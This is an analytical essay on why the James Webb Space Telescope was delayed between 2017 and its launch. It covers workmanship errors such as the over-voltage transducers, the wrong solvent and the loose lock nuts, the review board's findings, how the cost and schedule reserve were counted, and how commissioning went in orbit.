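The spacecraft's pressure transducers are sensors in the propulsion system that help controllers monitor how much fuel is left. In April 2017, according to GAO, a technician applied too much voltage to them and damaged them beyond repair. The technician had misinterpreted a step in the written procedure and connected the test wiring incorrectly. Bush dates the accident to June 2016.

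An inspector should have caught this before anyone switched on the power. But the 2018 review board, whose report NASA published, found that the inspector had taken the technician's word that the wiring was correct without looking at it. The procedure was also at fault, because its instructions for applying the voltage were not clear enough.

Technicians had to weld new transducers into a spacecraft that was already largely assembled. Some of the early welds were defective and had to be replaced with brazed joints, in which a molten filler metal bonds the parts. According to Smith (2018), a presentation from NASA's Webb program office, the damage delayed the launch by three months. GAO gives a lower figure of 1.25 months, but this measures the schedule reserve used, not the launch delay. It also includes some trouble with sunshield hardware.

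The transducers had no known fault before the accident. The builders broke them with their own test equipment, so the three months only restored the spacecraft to its earlier condition.

### The wrong solvent

In May 2017, a leak check found that eight of the 16 thruster valves did not meet their specification. The thrusters control which way the observatory points, and leaking propellant would shorten its life. Investigators traced the leaks to the seals inside the valves and concluded that the most likely cause was a solvent workers had used to clean the valves several years earlier.

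Jim Bridenstine, NASA's administrator, told a House hearing in July 2018 that, as he understood it, the technician had asked permission to use the solvent and the mission assurance staff, who were responsible for quality, had approved. Their approval was of little use because they knew no more about the seals than the technician did. Nobody had asked the company that made the valves, and the cleaning procedure did not require anyone to. In The Space Review's *Too big to fail?* (2018), Tom Young, who chaired the review board, calls this "really a mistake that should not have happened".

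Northrop Grumman removed all 16 valves for refurbishment. While reinstalling the thrusters as part of this repair, a technician applied too much voltage to a component, the same kind of error that had destroyed the transducers. Popular Science's *NASA's most anticipated new telescope just got delayed again* identifies the component as a catalyst heater. Replacing it delayed the reinstallation by a month.

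Smith counts 320 days of work on the valves but only two months of launch delay, because other work could continue during the repair. The repair therefore took far more of the engineers' attention than one would guess from the launch dates.

### The first unfolding of the sunshield

Northrop Grumman first unfolded the flight sunshield in October 2017, which took 30 days longer than planned. Bush called this the largest cause of the recent delays, because every later folding and unfolding would also take longer than the schedule allowed. Smith attributes four months of the launch delay to it.

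The cable that snagged during this test (in November, according to Menzel and colleagues) belonged to one of the six tensioning systems that pull the sunshield's layers into shape. The spacecraft's own electronics were driving these systems for the first time. Smith says adding guards caused a one-month delay. The redesign continued after the 2018 review.

Workers also found several tears in the sunshield's film, the longest about 10 centimetres. Repairing them took another two months. The sunshield was so large that the team had to raise it off the floor, and technicians manoeuvred several lifts around it at once to reach the damage.

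Accounts of why the film tore differ, though all of them could be true. Popular Science describes the tears as an engineering problem that nobody was likely to find before testing. Program officials told GAO that a workmanship error had contributed, while SpaceNews reported that slack in the cables had. Nobody had built a sunshield like this one before, and an earlier check could have caught a workmanship error but probably not every way the thin film and moving cables could damage each other.

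The snag is easier to classify because the fault was in the original design. The unfolding test found it, as intended.

### Nuts tightened flush

The sunshield was folded under protective covers for launch. At the end of April 2018, Northrop Grumman finished an acoustic test that exposed the spacecraft half of the telescope to simulated launch noise. An inspection afterward found loose hardware in the lower part of the spacecraft, though the test had seemed to go well. Fasteners from the sunshield covers had come undone.

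The cause was a safety measure taken because engineers had worried, several years earlier, about the ends of the bolts that held the covers' hardware. Bush says the original fasteners were sharp and tearing the covers, and the review board describes a risk that they would snag the film. To remove the sharp ends, workers tightened the nuts only until they were flush with the ends of the bolts.

These were lock nuts, which are meant to stay tight under vibration. A typical lock nut grips the bolt's thread with a section at its outer end, so the bolt has to pass all the way through. If the bolt stops flush with the nut, the locking section may have little or nothing to grip. The new arrangement removed the risk to the film, but the nuts could now work loose.

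The engineers who approved the change could have caught this by asking whether the nuts would still lock. NASA could also have specified how tightly to turn them, and Bridenstine told the hearing that NASA was at fault for not doing so. Young said he assumed that Northrop Grumman had documented the change and written it into a procedure, which a subcontractor then followed, though the board had not gone through all the paperwork. If he was right, the people who installed the nuts followed their instructions.

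Engineers would normally test a part like this by itself before installing it, but project officials told GAO that the covers' design made it impossible to test them separately under realistic conditions. The covers got their first realistic test on the spacecraft, years after the change. By then, a fault in a few small nuts meant stopping the tests of the whole spacecraft half to remove and repair the covers.

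NASA expected the repairs to take about 5.5 months. At the end of June, Spaceflight Now's *Webb's launch delayed to 2021 at an extra cost of nearly $1 billion* reported that workers still had not found some of the missing pieces. Any left inside the spacecraft could have interfered with its moving parts. Zurbuchen said the team would keep looking until it was certain it had found them all.

### Design issue or human error

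GAO called the loose fasteners a "design issue", but Young listed them for Congress as a human error ("improperly installed") and also as an embedded problem, his review board's term for a latent fault.

The two accounts agree on the facts. The board counted mistakes by people who write procedures as human error, along with mistakes by people who work on the hardware. Young told reporters that correcting the installation procedure would have prevented the problem. GAO traced the failure to the decision behind that procedure.

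The label still matters because it suggests a remedy. If a worker installed a part badly, the project needs better training and inspection. Those would have saved the transducers, but they probably would not have caught the fasteners, because an inspector would have found that the fasteners matched the instructions. To catch them, an engineer would have had to go back to the design change and check what else it affected.

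Calling the fasteners a design issue also makes the delay look less avoidable than it was, because it groups them with the snagged cable, an unwelcome discovery about a new kind of machine. Lock nuts are ordinary parts, and engineers did not need an acoustic test to learn how they work. The fault also came from the builders' attempt to fix something else. The repair was therefore rework, even though the mistake was one of design.

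### What the review board found

NASA had ordered the independent review before the acoustic test, because of the earlier delays. Young, who led the review, had directed Goddard and later been president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta. His board had two months. Its members heard presentations from NASA, Northrop Grumman and the institute that would operate the telescope, held informal discussions, interviewed selected people at different levels without naming them, and analysed the schedule.

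Young told Congress that the board had not traced the history of each faulty part, because its task was to work out how to finish the telescope successfully. The board's account of the causes of the errors therefore rests on the judgement of experienced managers and engineers.

Young gave five causes for the 29-month delay since the 2011 plan: human error, embedded problems, inexperience with new parts such as the sunshield, too much optimism, and the complexity of the observatory. These causes overlap. The solvent mistake was both a human error and an embedded problem, and inexperience with the sunshield helps explain why the schedule was too optimistic. The board did not say how much of the delay each one caused.

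It was more specific about working conditions at Northrop Grumman. Prolonged second shifts and overtime were hurting morale and performance, especially among the many employees with young families. The company did not seem to have enough experts to staff the second shift fully. The third shift was even more thinly staffed, and volunteers filled some shifts. About 70% of the remaining work was scheduled for six- or seven-day weeks, which left little room to catch up by adding hours.

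Even so, the project completed only about half of the tasks scheduled for each period from July 2017 to March 2018. Outside supervision was also limited. Before April 2018, the Defense Contract Management Agency, which checked quality at the plant for NASA, was mostly present for only one shift a day. NASA's managers attended only some of the meetings where teams reviewed a procedure before carrying it out.

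Reports of problems also became milder as they moved up through NASA. The board found that summaries for senior officials could be read as playing down the severity of problems. Some charts used yellow for a "minor issue", although in NASA's reviews yellow is supposed to mark something that could compromise the project.

Tired people make more mistakes, so these conditions may help explain the torn film and the damaged heater. They cannot explain the solvent and fastener errors, which happened several years earlier, when the project still had months of reserve. Having time in the schedule did not prevent those errors, and they stayed hidden until someone tested the valves for leaks and exposed the covers to launch-level noise.

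The board's main concern about the schedule was that "the project will forego assurance of mission success to regain schedule". It saw a danger that workers and junior managers would quietly accept small risks to save a few days, and that the project manager would lose track of how much risk had built up. It did not accuse the leaders of NASA or Northrop Grumman of wanting to trade reliability for time.

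A senior NASA official who specialises in workmanship gave GAO a similar warning. When a project is late, the official said, companies tend to let their experts skip quality paperwork, which can lead to errors. Webb's project officials replied that they did not think this applied to them. Neither the board nor GAO showed that schedule pressure had caused any of the four problems.

### Counting the months and the money

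The board estimated the cost of the delay by multiplying its length by the project's average spending over the previous seven months:

29 months × $34.7 million a month = about $1,006 million

This is where the $1 billion figure comes from. It is a rough estimate because it assumes level spending until launch. NASA's own plan added $828 million to the telescope's lifetime cost.

According to Spaceflight Now, Young attributed about a year and a half of delay and $600 million to "simple fixes that were not implemented". The cost probably follows from the length of the delay, since eighteen months at $34.7 million a month comes to $625 million.

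The 18-month figure is harder to reproduce. In April 2018, before the acoustic test, Smith broke down the delay up to that point by cause. That delay also totaled 18 months, by coincidence. The table adds GAO's figure for the fasteners and a remainder to bring the total to 29 months.

| What took the time | Months | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Slower unfolding and folding of the sunshield | 4 | Underestimated work |
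| Tears in the sunshield | 2 | Mostly rework |
| Guards against snagged cables | 1 | Repair of an original design fault |
| Leaking thruster valves | 2 | Rework |
| Damaged transducers | 3 | Rework |
| Revised plan for later tests | 3 | Underestimated work and added verification |
| New schedule reserve | 3 | Reserve |
| Loose fasteners | 5.5 | Rework |
| Remainder | about 5.5 | Mostly more realistic estimates |

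The three human errors that Young named to Congress were the solvent, the wiring and the fasteners. In the table they add up to 10.5 months, or 12.5 with the tears. The board's analysis attributed a longer delay to the fasteners. Before the acoustic test, the board had calculated a 70% chance of being ready by 1 August 2020. Afterwards, the date for the same 70% chance moved to 7 March 2021, about seven months later. Even with seven months for the fasteners and two for the tears, the total is only 14.

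Young may have included slow work or extra checking that resulted from the errors, but the board's report does not show how he arrived at 18 months. A cautious estimate is that avoidable mistakes caused about 11 to 18 months of the 29-month delay, which is more than a third of it even at the low end.

Much of the rest corrected a plan that had been too optimistic. Young told reporters that even the May 2020 date had allowed too little time for the remaining work. The board chose March 2021 because its analysis gave an 80% chance of being ready by then. That analysis excluded new mistakes or latent faults that would take several months to fix, although the project had just had several.

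### Was it only rework?

There is a good case that repairing these errors made Webb no more reliable than it would have been without them. If the technician had wired the transducers correctly and someone had asked the valve maker about the solvent, Webb would have had working transducers and sound valves in 2017 without months of repairs. Young told Congress that these were "problems we know how to prevent" and contrasted them with the sunshield, where the builders had no earlier example to learn from.

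The repairs also carried risks. Technicians had to cut into a finished propulsion system, make new joints and reconnect its wiring, and in doing so they produced defective welds and damaged a heater. A spacecraft repaired this way is not obviously more reliable than one that never needed the repairs.

Bush defended the delay, telling Congress that the tests had served their purpose by finding problems before launch. He admitted that his company had contributed to the delays and had lacked a clear enough cleaning process. But he argued that some human error was to be expected on a one-of-a-kind project, and that finding and fixing the faults would help the sunshield work in orbit.

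Bush had an obvious interest in describing his company's mistakes as successful tests. His argument fails for the transducers because the test wiring caused that damage. It is much stronger for the valves, the cable and the fasteners. All three faults were already in the spacecraft, and people had missed two of them for years. A leak check, an unfolding and an acoustic test exposed them while engineers could still reach the hardware.

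All three tests were part of the plan for an October 2018 launch, however, so NASA needed the delay to repair the faults, not to find them. Whether a telescope launched that October without the repairs would have failed is a separate question. When the fasteners came loose, the project stopped testing, investigated and accepted a new launch date, even though that date would break the spending cap set by Congress.

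The three months for revising the later tests were the closest thing to planned extra assurance. While shaking the telescope half at Goddard, engineers had concluded that they needed more runs at slower speeds. They had also learned that doing tests one after another was less risky than doing several at once. Applying those lessons to the spacecraft half took longer, but it reduced the chance of another mistake and made unexpected results easier to interpret.

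### What Northrop Grumman lost

NASA paid Northrop Grumman's costs, including the cost of repairing the company's own errors, and the company's profit came from award fees. For April to September 2017, the company earned about 56% of the available fee. NASA cited workmanship errors on the propulsion system, schedule delays, and weaknesses in management and quality control. The company earned no award fee for the next six months.

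The zero reflected NASA's rating of "unacceptable" on cost and schedule. NASA rated the company's technical work "excellent", while noting continuing problems with quality control. The mistakes hurt the company's profit mainly because they made the telescope late and expensive. An error that stayed hidden and delayed nothing would not have lowered these ratings.

NASA also removed $28 million, less than one month of the project's spending, from the roughly $60 million in fees still available through commissioning. Cowing (2018) noted in *Northrop Grumman CEO's Evasive Webb Space Telescope Testimony* that Bush could not confirm to Congress that anyone had lost their job over the errors.

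At the hearing, the committee's chairman asked Bush whether the company would pay the $800 million by which the telescope would exceed its cap. Bush refused, saying payment would turn the agreement into something like a fixed-price contract and damage the company's working relationship with NASA.

Young suggested pooling all the fees NASA had not yet awarded and paying them according to the quantity and quality of the data Webb returned from orbit. This would have largely reversed the 2013 change to the contract's incentives. Bush said the company was willing to go further and also risk the fees it had already earned on whether the telescope worked in orbit.

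## Mid-2018 to launch: audits, redesigns and more repairs

In its June 2018 plan, NASA moved the launch to March 2021 and refilled the schedule reserve to 293 days, almost twice what Goddard's rules required. The project controlled 173 of those days, which led up to an internal target of November 2020. Headquarters kept the other 120 for the months between November and March.

According to GAO, the plan added $828 million to the telescope's cost, of which $61 million was for carrying out the review board's recommendations and other measures to improve the chance of success. That $61 million was about 7% of the increase, and less than two months of spending at the project's 2018 rate. NASA seems to have spent more than twelve times as much on catching up as on making the telescope more reliable.

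The comparison is misleading, though, because the $61 million covers only what NASA added to its original test plan. Contractors had delivered nearly all the hardware by 2018, so most of the remaining money went on wages. The workers who repaired the sunshield covers also had to shake the spacecraft, run it in a vacuum chamber and practise unfolding it, and NASA paid for all of that from the other $767 million. Nobody published how much went on repairs and how much on testing.

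To help choose the additions, the review board had asked Goddard, Northrop Grumman and Webb's future operator, the Space Telescope Science Institute, for the ten ideas each thought would most improve the chance of success if money and time did not matter. Goddard merged the lists, and NASA paid for the items it selected.

### Searching for latent faults

The board also wanted the built telescope searched for faults like the badly tightened lock nuts. Northrop Grumman used its experience to choose where to look, while NASA ranked areas by risk and brought in Goddard experts. They concentrated on parts that nobody had fully tested, that depended on careful handwork, or whose design had changed late.

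Much of the work was reading paperwork, and the Webb Independent Review Board's *James Webb Space Telescope Independent Review Board Assessment Report* (2019) gives several examples. Engineers checked 832 drawings for fasteners that might work loose and flagged 19 that departed from the company's standard practice. A stud in the sunshield's release devices had received the wrong heat treatment, but it passed a strength test, so they left it alone. They also found gaps in the work meant to show that the repaired sunshield covers would hold, which led to a more realistic model of the launch loads and more testing. Another check showed that the covers could move further than expected and might damage a radiator, so the team added bumpers.

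None of these audits had uncovered a catastrophic fault by February 2019. Perhaps few were left, but the audits also mostly excluded the propulsion system, the electronics, the single-point failures and the telescope half, because other reviews and tests had covered them. Within two months, two electronic units failed. Checking drawings might not have prevented these failures, since bad workmanship at a subcontractor caused at least one of them.

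The audits did not end concerns about fasteners either. GAO reports that by early 2021 the project was tracking a new concern about imprecise instructions for tightening them. This was similar to the fault that had prompted the audits, but the project considered it unlikely to cause harm.

### More inspectors, and permission to stop

Before April 2018, NASA's managers took turns at Northrop Grumman's plant. After that, one or two senior managers were always there, along with 7 to 40 Goddard engineers, depending on the day's work. The Defense Contract Management Agency extended its checks to two shifts a day, seven days a week. NASA managers began attending every meeting where teams reviewed a procedure before carrying it out.

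Northrop Grumman updated 191 of its processes and gave its integration and test staff 5,600 hours of training. It recalled design engineers who had moved to other work and made them responsible for their parts until the end of commissioning. In direct response to the transducer accident, inspectors now had to sign that they had personally checked a job.

The company also began to reward workers who stopped a job because something looked wrong. In an example GAO gives, an employee noticed that a thermal protection flap was in the wrong place while a radiator panel was being unfolded. Technicians had swapped two flaps, and they corrected the mistake before going on.

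Northrop Grumman told GAO that these changes coincided with fewer accidents and near misses, but GAO's reports contain no figures to support this.

Extra inspection should in theory help, however. *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, 2022) treats the assembly of a release device as a series of steps. A defect flies only if a worker introduces it and every later inspection misses it, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a step goes wrong once in 1,000 times and that each of two inspections misses one defect in ten. Then only one device in 100,000 flies with that defect. But the calculation assumes that the inspections are independent, and an inspector who takes the technician's word, as one did with the transducers, adds no protection.

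From early 2019, the project tightened its checks on the 344 single-point failures. Kalia and colleagues describe three levels of scrutiny. For the least critical steps, NASA reviewed the data afterwards. For others, a NASA engineer watched the work and could sign it off later. At the strictest level, work stopped until NASA had taken part in the inspection and signed. The plans for the launch site alone contained about 600 inspection points.

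Kalia and colleagues say this system contributed significantly to the successful unfolding, but several of them helped to run it, and they had no telescope built without it for comparison. The system was still clearly added verification, because the project introduced it late and on top of the existing control plans.

### Preparing for trouble in space

Webb had four working groups involved in commissioning but nobody in overall charge, whereas each of NASA's Mars landers has one senior engineer responsible for the landing from design to touchdown. On the board's advice, the project appointed a commissioning manager in October 2018 and built an organisation around the post in April 2019.

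By November 2020, the project had 207 contingency plans for launch, commissioning and operation. This planning led engineers to decide to install a newer battery, which would give controllers more time to deal with a problem. Engineers also prepared software to spin and vibrate the observatory if something failed to unfold.

In 2018, the board found that no test bed represented the whole observatory, that the sunshield was the largest gap, and that some existing simulators were not very realistic. The project planned a new simulator to study how the sunshield's cables might snag, with the initial hardware due in May 2019. It also added ten pre-launch activities, including more rehearsals of the unfolding and of emergencies.

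Officials told GAO that some risks had no contingency plan because there might be no practical way to deal with them in orbit. If a release device failed completely, for example, controllers could shake the observatory but could not send anyone to cut the sunshield free.

### The board's second look

In February 2019, Young's board assessed NASA's response to its 32 recommendations and judged it high in quality overall. The board rated 21 of the responses appropriate, eight appropriate but in need of more work, and three inadequate. SpaceNews reported that Young compared the 29 appropriate responses to grades of A or A-minus.

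Four of the eight incomplete responses were about communication. The gaps in the audits and in commissioning mattered more for reliability. The board wanted NASA to audit the telescope half too, even though it thought a latent fault there was unlikely. It also wanted people from outside the project to review the commissioning plans.

Two of the inadequate responses came from one disagreement. The board wanted Goddard's director to be responsible for the whole project, but NASA reduced the director's role, saying that a more direct line to headquarters would make accountability clearer and decisions faster. The board predicted that the change would "significantly reduce the probability of JWST success".

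The third disagreement was over the rocket. The board wanted NASA's launch experts to be accountable for the Ariane 5, as they were for American rockets. The experts were unwilling, and NASA argued that it was impossible because the European Space Agency was providing and managing the launch. But the experts got to attend more of the European reviews, which a minority of the board thought was enough.

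In October 2019, NASA recorded all 32 recommendations as closed. It had done more work on most of the incomplete ones, but the board's job had ended in February, so NASA was judging its own response.

### What engineers found

The table lists the main problems of this period, how they came to light and how serious they could have been.

| Problem | How it came to light | Could it have ended the mission? | Response |
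|---|---|---|---|
| 501 substandard bolts | Another Northrop Grumman program had found such bolts deficient | Only if they were too weak, and tests showed they were not | Kept |
| Backup side of a release actuator failed | Test during integration, September 2019 | Yes, if both sides of one actuator failed | Redesigned |
| Some release devices possibly too weak | Reassessment of launch loads, which earlier tests had not fully covered | Yes | Stronger version built and tested |
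| Slack in sunshield cables | Planned unfolding test in 2017, then an audit and further tests | Yes | New clips and cable routes |
| Air trapped in the folded sunshield | Concern raised by the project office | Probably, if it badly damaged the sunshield | Rocket modified, sunshield patched |
| Faulty amplifier and processor | Preparation for a planned vacuum test, 2019 | Possibly, since the telescope needed such units to send data | Replaced |
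| Blanket around the mirror too tight when cold | Modelling and inspection, 2018 | No, but it could have spoiled the images | Loosened |

The audits confirmed or extended several of these concerns, but planned tests and engineering analysis revealed most of the dangerous ones. The problem with the bolts was found only because someone had noticed it on a different spacecraft, which no schedule for Webb could have guaranteed.

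The actuator is the best example of a gain in reliability. In each release device, a pin ran through the folded layers of the sunshield, and a split nut held it in place. To release the pin, an electric current broke a fuse wire, which freed a second wire wound around the nut. The nut then opened, and a spring pushed the pin out. The sunshield had 107 of these devices, and Webb had 178 such actuators in total. Each actuator could be fired in two ways, but only one of the two worked in the September 2019 test.

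That fault alone would not have ended the mission, because the other side fired. But it suggested that the backup that all the actuators relied on might be weaker than engineers had thought. The supplier redesigned the actuator with a thicker restraining wire, and workers began installing the new ones in early 2021.

The investigation also showed that the supplier's reliability estimate used neither test data nor experience from earlier flights. Using conservative assumptions, Kalia and colleagues re-estimated reliability at 99.94% to 99.96% per device. If all 178 devices had to work and failures were independent, the chance of no failures would be only about 90% to 93%. The true figure was probably higher, but a small improvement to each device clearly mattered a great deal.

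The trapped air was harder to fix. A rocket's nose cone, or fairing, lets air out through vents as the rocket climbs. If too much pressure remained when the fairing opened, air trapped between the sunshield's folded layers could expand suddenly and strain them. The European partners changed the vents to open fully and sealed the honeycomb walls, which had been leaking air into the fairing.

An Ariane flight in August 2020 showed that these changes had achieved only about half of the pressure reduction NASA wanted. Engineers then reviewed the requirement with better data and concluded that the sunshield could tolerate more pressure than they had believed. They also strengthened one of its five layers with patches.

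One would expect a project under schedule pressure to relax a requirement after failing to meet it. Project officials reasonably explained that the original limit rested on deliberately cautious assumptions, but GAO reported their conclusion without testing it independently.

### Where the 293 days went

Repairs to the covers used up the first part of the reserve. Managers had set aside four weeks of it, but workers found tears and pinholes after taking the covers off and needed about four and a half weeks. The spacecraft half's vibration test then took longer than the board had expected, though the board thought the extra time was justified.

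The delay caused by rework on one half of the observatory gave engineers time to correct an original design fault in the telescope half. They found that the blanket that keeps stray light away from the mirror would shrink in the cold and pull on the outer mirror segments, so they loosened its connections.

In March and April 2019, as engineers prepared the spacecraft half for its vacuum test, an amplifier for the radio signal to Earth and a processor that handles commands and data developed power faults. NASA did not think the faults were related. It attributed the amplifier's failure to a subcontractor's workmanship and traced the processor's to particular circuit cards. The two faults used up about 17 weeks of reserve.

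GAO reported that by October 2019 the project had used 224 of its 293 days of schedule reserve, or 76%. It had joined the two halves of the observatory only two months earlier. The amplifier and processor accounted for roughly half of the days used.

The total would have been higher if Northrop Grumman had not found ways to save time. It proposed changes that would save 65 days, 46 of them by streamlining the vibration tests and opening a panel on the spacecraft once instead of several times. Opening the panel less often probably also reduced the chance of an accident. Shortening tests is more worrying, because the board had warned in 2018 against giving up assurance to regain time. NASA reviewed the proposals before accepting them, and in 2020 the project used some of its reserve for an additional vibration test.

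### A 12 percent chance

A joint analysis of cost and schedule estimates the chance that a project will meet both its budget and its launch date, given the known risks and the uncertainty about the cost and length of the remaining work. In 2018, NASA had not updated its analysis for Webb. NASA's associate administrator argued that an estimate of the schedule was enough, because wages made up nearly all the remaining cost. GAO disagreed and recommended a new analysis, which the project finished in October 2019.

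The result was a 12% chance of launching by March 2021. NASA normally requires a 70% chance, which corresponded to July 2021. Less than a year and a half earlier, the review board had estimated an 80% chance of being ready by late March 2021. The two analyses may have used different methods, but the board's estimate also left out new faults that would take months to fix, and the project had since had two.

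NASA kept the March date but planned to reassess it in spring 2020. Then the pandemic reduced the number of people who could work at the plant, and in July NASA moved the launch to 31 October 2021. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *James Webb Space Telescope Slips Another 7 Months to October 2021*, program director Greg Robinson attributed three of the seven months to the pandemic and two to technical problems. The remaining two were new schedule reserve.

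Before the pandemic began, the 2019 analysis had pointed to a delay of about four months, which matches the four months that Robinson did not blame on the pandemic. The pandemic made the delay longer, but the telescope would very probably have missed March 2021 anyway.

Some of the pandemic months were also useful. Between April and September 2020, people from NASA, Northrop Grumman and the operating institute reviewed nine areas of commissioning and listed 152 items to follow up. This supports Menzel and colleagues' claim that the team used the slowdown for in-depth reviews, although it might have done them anyway.

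The new schedule had 86 days of reserve. In January 2021, less than a year before launch, the project used about 24 of them to repair several small tears in the sunshield, patch places that were likely to wear, and make up time lost to the pandemic. The main radio transponder and its backup also behaved abnormally and had to go back to their maker.

### When another test would do harm

The team finished the last planned unfolding of the sunshield in December 2020. That month, Goddard's director asked two engineers from outside the project, Jesse Leitner and Tupper Hyde, to assess the telescope's overall risk. Among other things, they had to consider whether to unfold the sunshield again. They describe the assessment in Aerospace America's *How NASA Decided Webb Was Ready* (2022).

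The case for another test was strong. No unfolding had gone entirely as planned, and each had led engineers to correct or improve something. They had made some of these changes after the last full test of the observatory, so nobody had tested the complete system in its final form. Engineers on an ordinary spacecraft, given time and money, would repeat a difficult operation until it worked several times in a row.

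Leitner and Hyde concluded that this would not work for Webb. They looked at the anomalies together and found that a growing share came from testing in gravity and from wear, which workers under pressure could make worse. Another unfolding would therefore probably produce another anomaly, which might be of little use in predicting how the sunshield would behave in space. They judged that more tests would "almost certainly" increase the risk.

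By their argument, the project could still have used further delay for inspections, simulations and rehearsals, but no longer for the test that people most wanted to see succeed.

They identified two main remaining risks. The more likely was that engineers had missed some interaction between parts that would moderately degrade the telescope's performance. The more serious was that gravity had hidden a fault, such as slack in a cable, that would stop the telescope from unfolding and end the mission. They gave this second risk the lowest likelihood on Goddard's scale, between 0.1% and 2%. That estimate covers hidden interactions and not the random failure of single devices, so it does not contradict the less favourable figures for the actuators. For the same reason, 2% was not an upper limit on the chance of losing the telescope.

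The project's own list of risks grew from 47 in November 2018 to 50 in October 2019, then fell to 39 in February 2021. These totals are a poor measure of safety, because a careful audit can lengthen the list and because the project had "accepted" 27 of the last 39, meaning that it considered them tolerable, not that it had removed them. Twenty-six risks would remain open at launch. Nine of those could have seriously harmed the mission, though the project rated the likelihood of all nine as low or very low.

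### The rocket and the launch site

The last delays had little to do with the telescope's construction. On two Ariane 5 flights, the rocket had accelerated unexpectedly when the fairing separated. The satellites reached orbit safely, but the operator suspended Ariane 5 launches to investigate. Before Webb could launch, the operator had to show on at least one flight that it had fixed the problem. NASA eventually set the launch for 18 December 2021.

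In November, while technicians were preparing to attach the telescope to the rocket, a clamp band came loose suddenly and sent a vibration through the observatory. NASA checked for damage, found none and moved the launch to 22 December. A communication fault between the observatory and the launch equipment delayed the launch by two more days, and bad weather delayed it by one more.

NASA had decided not to build a full stand-in for the observatory to rehearse the launch-site work. The board had accepted that this would not endanger the mission, but had warned that it would probably cause delays. A rehearsal might have revealed the problem with the clamp, though there is no evidence that it would have. Kalia and colleagues recommend that future missions extend their strictest checks to joining the spacecraft to its rocket, to avoid the kind of human error that occurred at Webb's launch site.

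### Verification or repair?

The telescope launched nine months later than the June 2018 plan had scheduled. About three months of the delay came from the pandemic, two from technical problems, and two from the rocket and the launch site. The other two were added as schedule reserve. None of the nine months was set aside mainly for added verification, although the new reserve allowed extra time for the final work on the sunshield.

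The 293 days of reserve in that plan also went mostly to repair. Work on the amplifier, the processor and the covers took about 21 weeks, or two-thirds of the days used by October 2019. Part of the rest went to verification, through the longer vibration test.

Yet this period added more assurance than any other since 2011, except perhaps the years when NASA replaced the detectors. Most of this work did not delay the launch, because people could audit drawings, write contingency plans and rehearse emergencies while others repaired the spacecraft. Engineers needed access to the hardware to install the redesigned actuators and cable clips, and the repairs gave them time to do it.

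Much of this work also began because of the earlier mistakes. The review board existed only because of the delays, and it asked for the audits and the commissioning manager. If the builders had made no errors, Webb might have launched in 2019 with fewer preparations for trouble in orbit. But NASA could have justified those preparations without a damaged spacecraft, and could have started many of them years earlier, when the project still had months of schedule reserve. Together, the recommendations and extra measures added less than two months of delay.

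## The flight since December 2021 and what one success can prove

The Ariane 5 released Webb within 3 metres per second of its target speed of 10,089 metres per second. Controllers finished the 50 major unfolding steps on 8 January 2022. A burn on 24 January put the telescope into its final orbit, and by 10 July the team had approved all 17 observing modes for science. Menzel and colleagues, who helped to build the telescope, write that commissioning went much more smoothly than anyone had expected, and that its anomalies were not unusual even for an ordinary mission.

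### New Year's Eve

The most worrying anomaly came on 31 December 2021, when controllers commanded one of the sunshield's protective covers to roll back. These were the covers whose fasteners had shaken loose in 2018. Two of the four switches that should have registered the movement still read "stowed". If the cover had stuck, it might have ended the mission.

The controllers stopped the sequence. *Lessons Learned from Operating NASA's James Webb Space Telescope* (Arvai, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team called in contingency staff, went through the telemetry, and used computer models and a full-size test model of the sunshield to look for indirect signs of what had happened. A few hours later, they found that a temperature sensor at the top of the instrument housing had gone from hot to cold at the moment of the command. The only plausible explanation was the shadow of an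 open cover. They concluded that the cover had rolled up in an unexpected way that did not trip the switches, and resumed the sequence.

Meanwhile, the pause had caused a second problem, because the power settings did not allow for a long stop in this half-unfolded state. Parts of the solar array were hotter than the settings were designed for, so the array supplied too little power and the battery, which was meant only for launch and emergencies, slowly began to drain. Controllers switched off equipment to save power, completed the next critical steps, and then corrected the settings. The 2018 review board had been slightly too optimistic in considering the half-unfolded observatory stable for long periods.

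Arvai and colleagues conclude that rehearsed procedures and a wide range of resources are critical when time is short. They include Webb's project manager and two of its operations managers, so they are judging events they took part in, but the events support their conclusion. A less practised team would probably have taken longer to find the shadow while the battery ran down.

It is harder to tell how much of this preparation came from the delay. The project had always planned rehearsals, but after 2018 it added more, along with the contingency plans and the newer battery. The battery may well have helped that night, although Arvai and colleagues do not compare it with the old one.

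### Sharper than required

The telescope's performance in orbit was also the first full check on the computer models that had replaced much of its testing. The table compares some requirements and predictions with measurements from *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* and from Menzel and colleagues. A milliarcsecond is roughly the width of a small coin seen from 4,000 kilometres away.

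| | Required | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the main mirror | 55 K or less | 35 to 55 K | 35 to 55 K |
| Image jitter | 7 milliarcseconds | 6 to 7 | about 1 |
| Mirror distortion after the worst-case turn | 54 nanometres | 14.6 | 18 |
| Timescale of that distortion | – | 5 to 6 days | 1.5 to 2 days |

The models predicted the temperatures correctly and overestimated the jitter. Distortion was somewhat larger than predicted and developed about three times as fast, but it stayed far inside the limit because the engineers had allowed for errors in their models.

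Image quality depends on the wave-front error, which measures how far the light waves reaching a detector depart from their ideal shape. The requirement for the main camera was 150 nanometres, and Webb routinely achieves 65 to 70. Menzel and colleagues call the optical performance roughly twice as good as required. That comparison makes Webb look slightly better than it should, because managers had loosened the requirement years earlier to limit costs. Webb was originally supposed to produce images as sharp as its mirror size allows at wavelengths down to 1 micrometre, but managers raised that limit to 2. In orbit, it achieves this sharpness down to about 1.1 micrometres, close to the original goal.

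The later delays contributed little to this sharpness, since the mirror segments were complete by December 2011. They also kept the mirrors in ground facilities much longer than planned, which increased the risk of dust collecting on them. The team controlled contamination carefully and brushed the mirrors clean, and the telescope transmits more light than required at every wavelength measured.

Loosening the blanket around the main mirror brought one small optical gain. In orbit, the blanket's remaining effect on the mirror is about 4.5 nanometres, roughly half what the models had predicted. The Houston cold test of 2017 had revealed a similar problem with a bundle of wiring, which strained the mirror's support structure whenever nearby heaters switched on and off. Engineers loosened the wiring too, but could not remove the effect entirely. Menzel and colleagues say that this small wobble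 now limits Webb's precision when it observes planets crossing in front of their stars.

### Faults that reached orbit

When the observatory detects a serious problem, it stops observing and enters safe mode. It did this seven times during commissioning and five more times in 15 days in December 2022.

All five December stoppages came from software or configuration problems in the interactions between the systems that point the observatory, lock it onto guide stars and run its observations automatically. Arvai and colleagues acknowledge that testing before launch had not caught every such case. The team studied the causes for three months and in summer 2023 introduced fixes that have prevented a recurrence.

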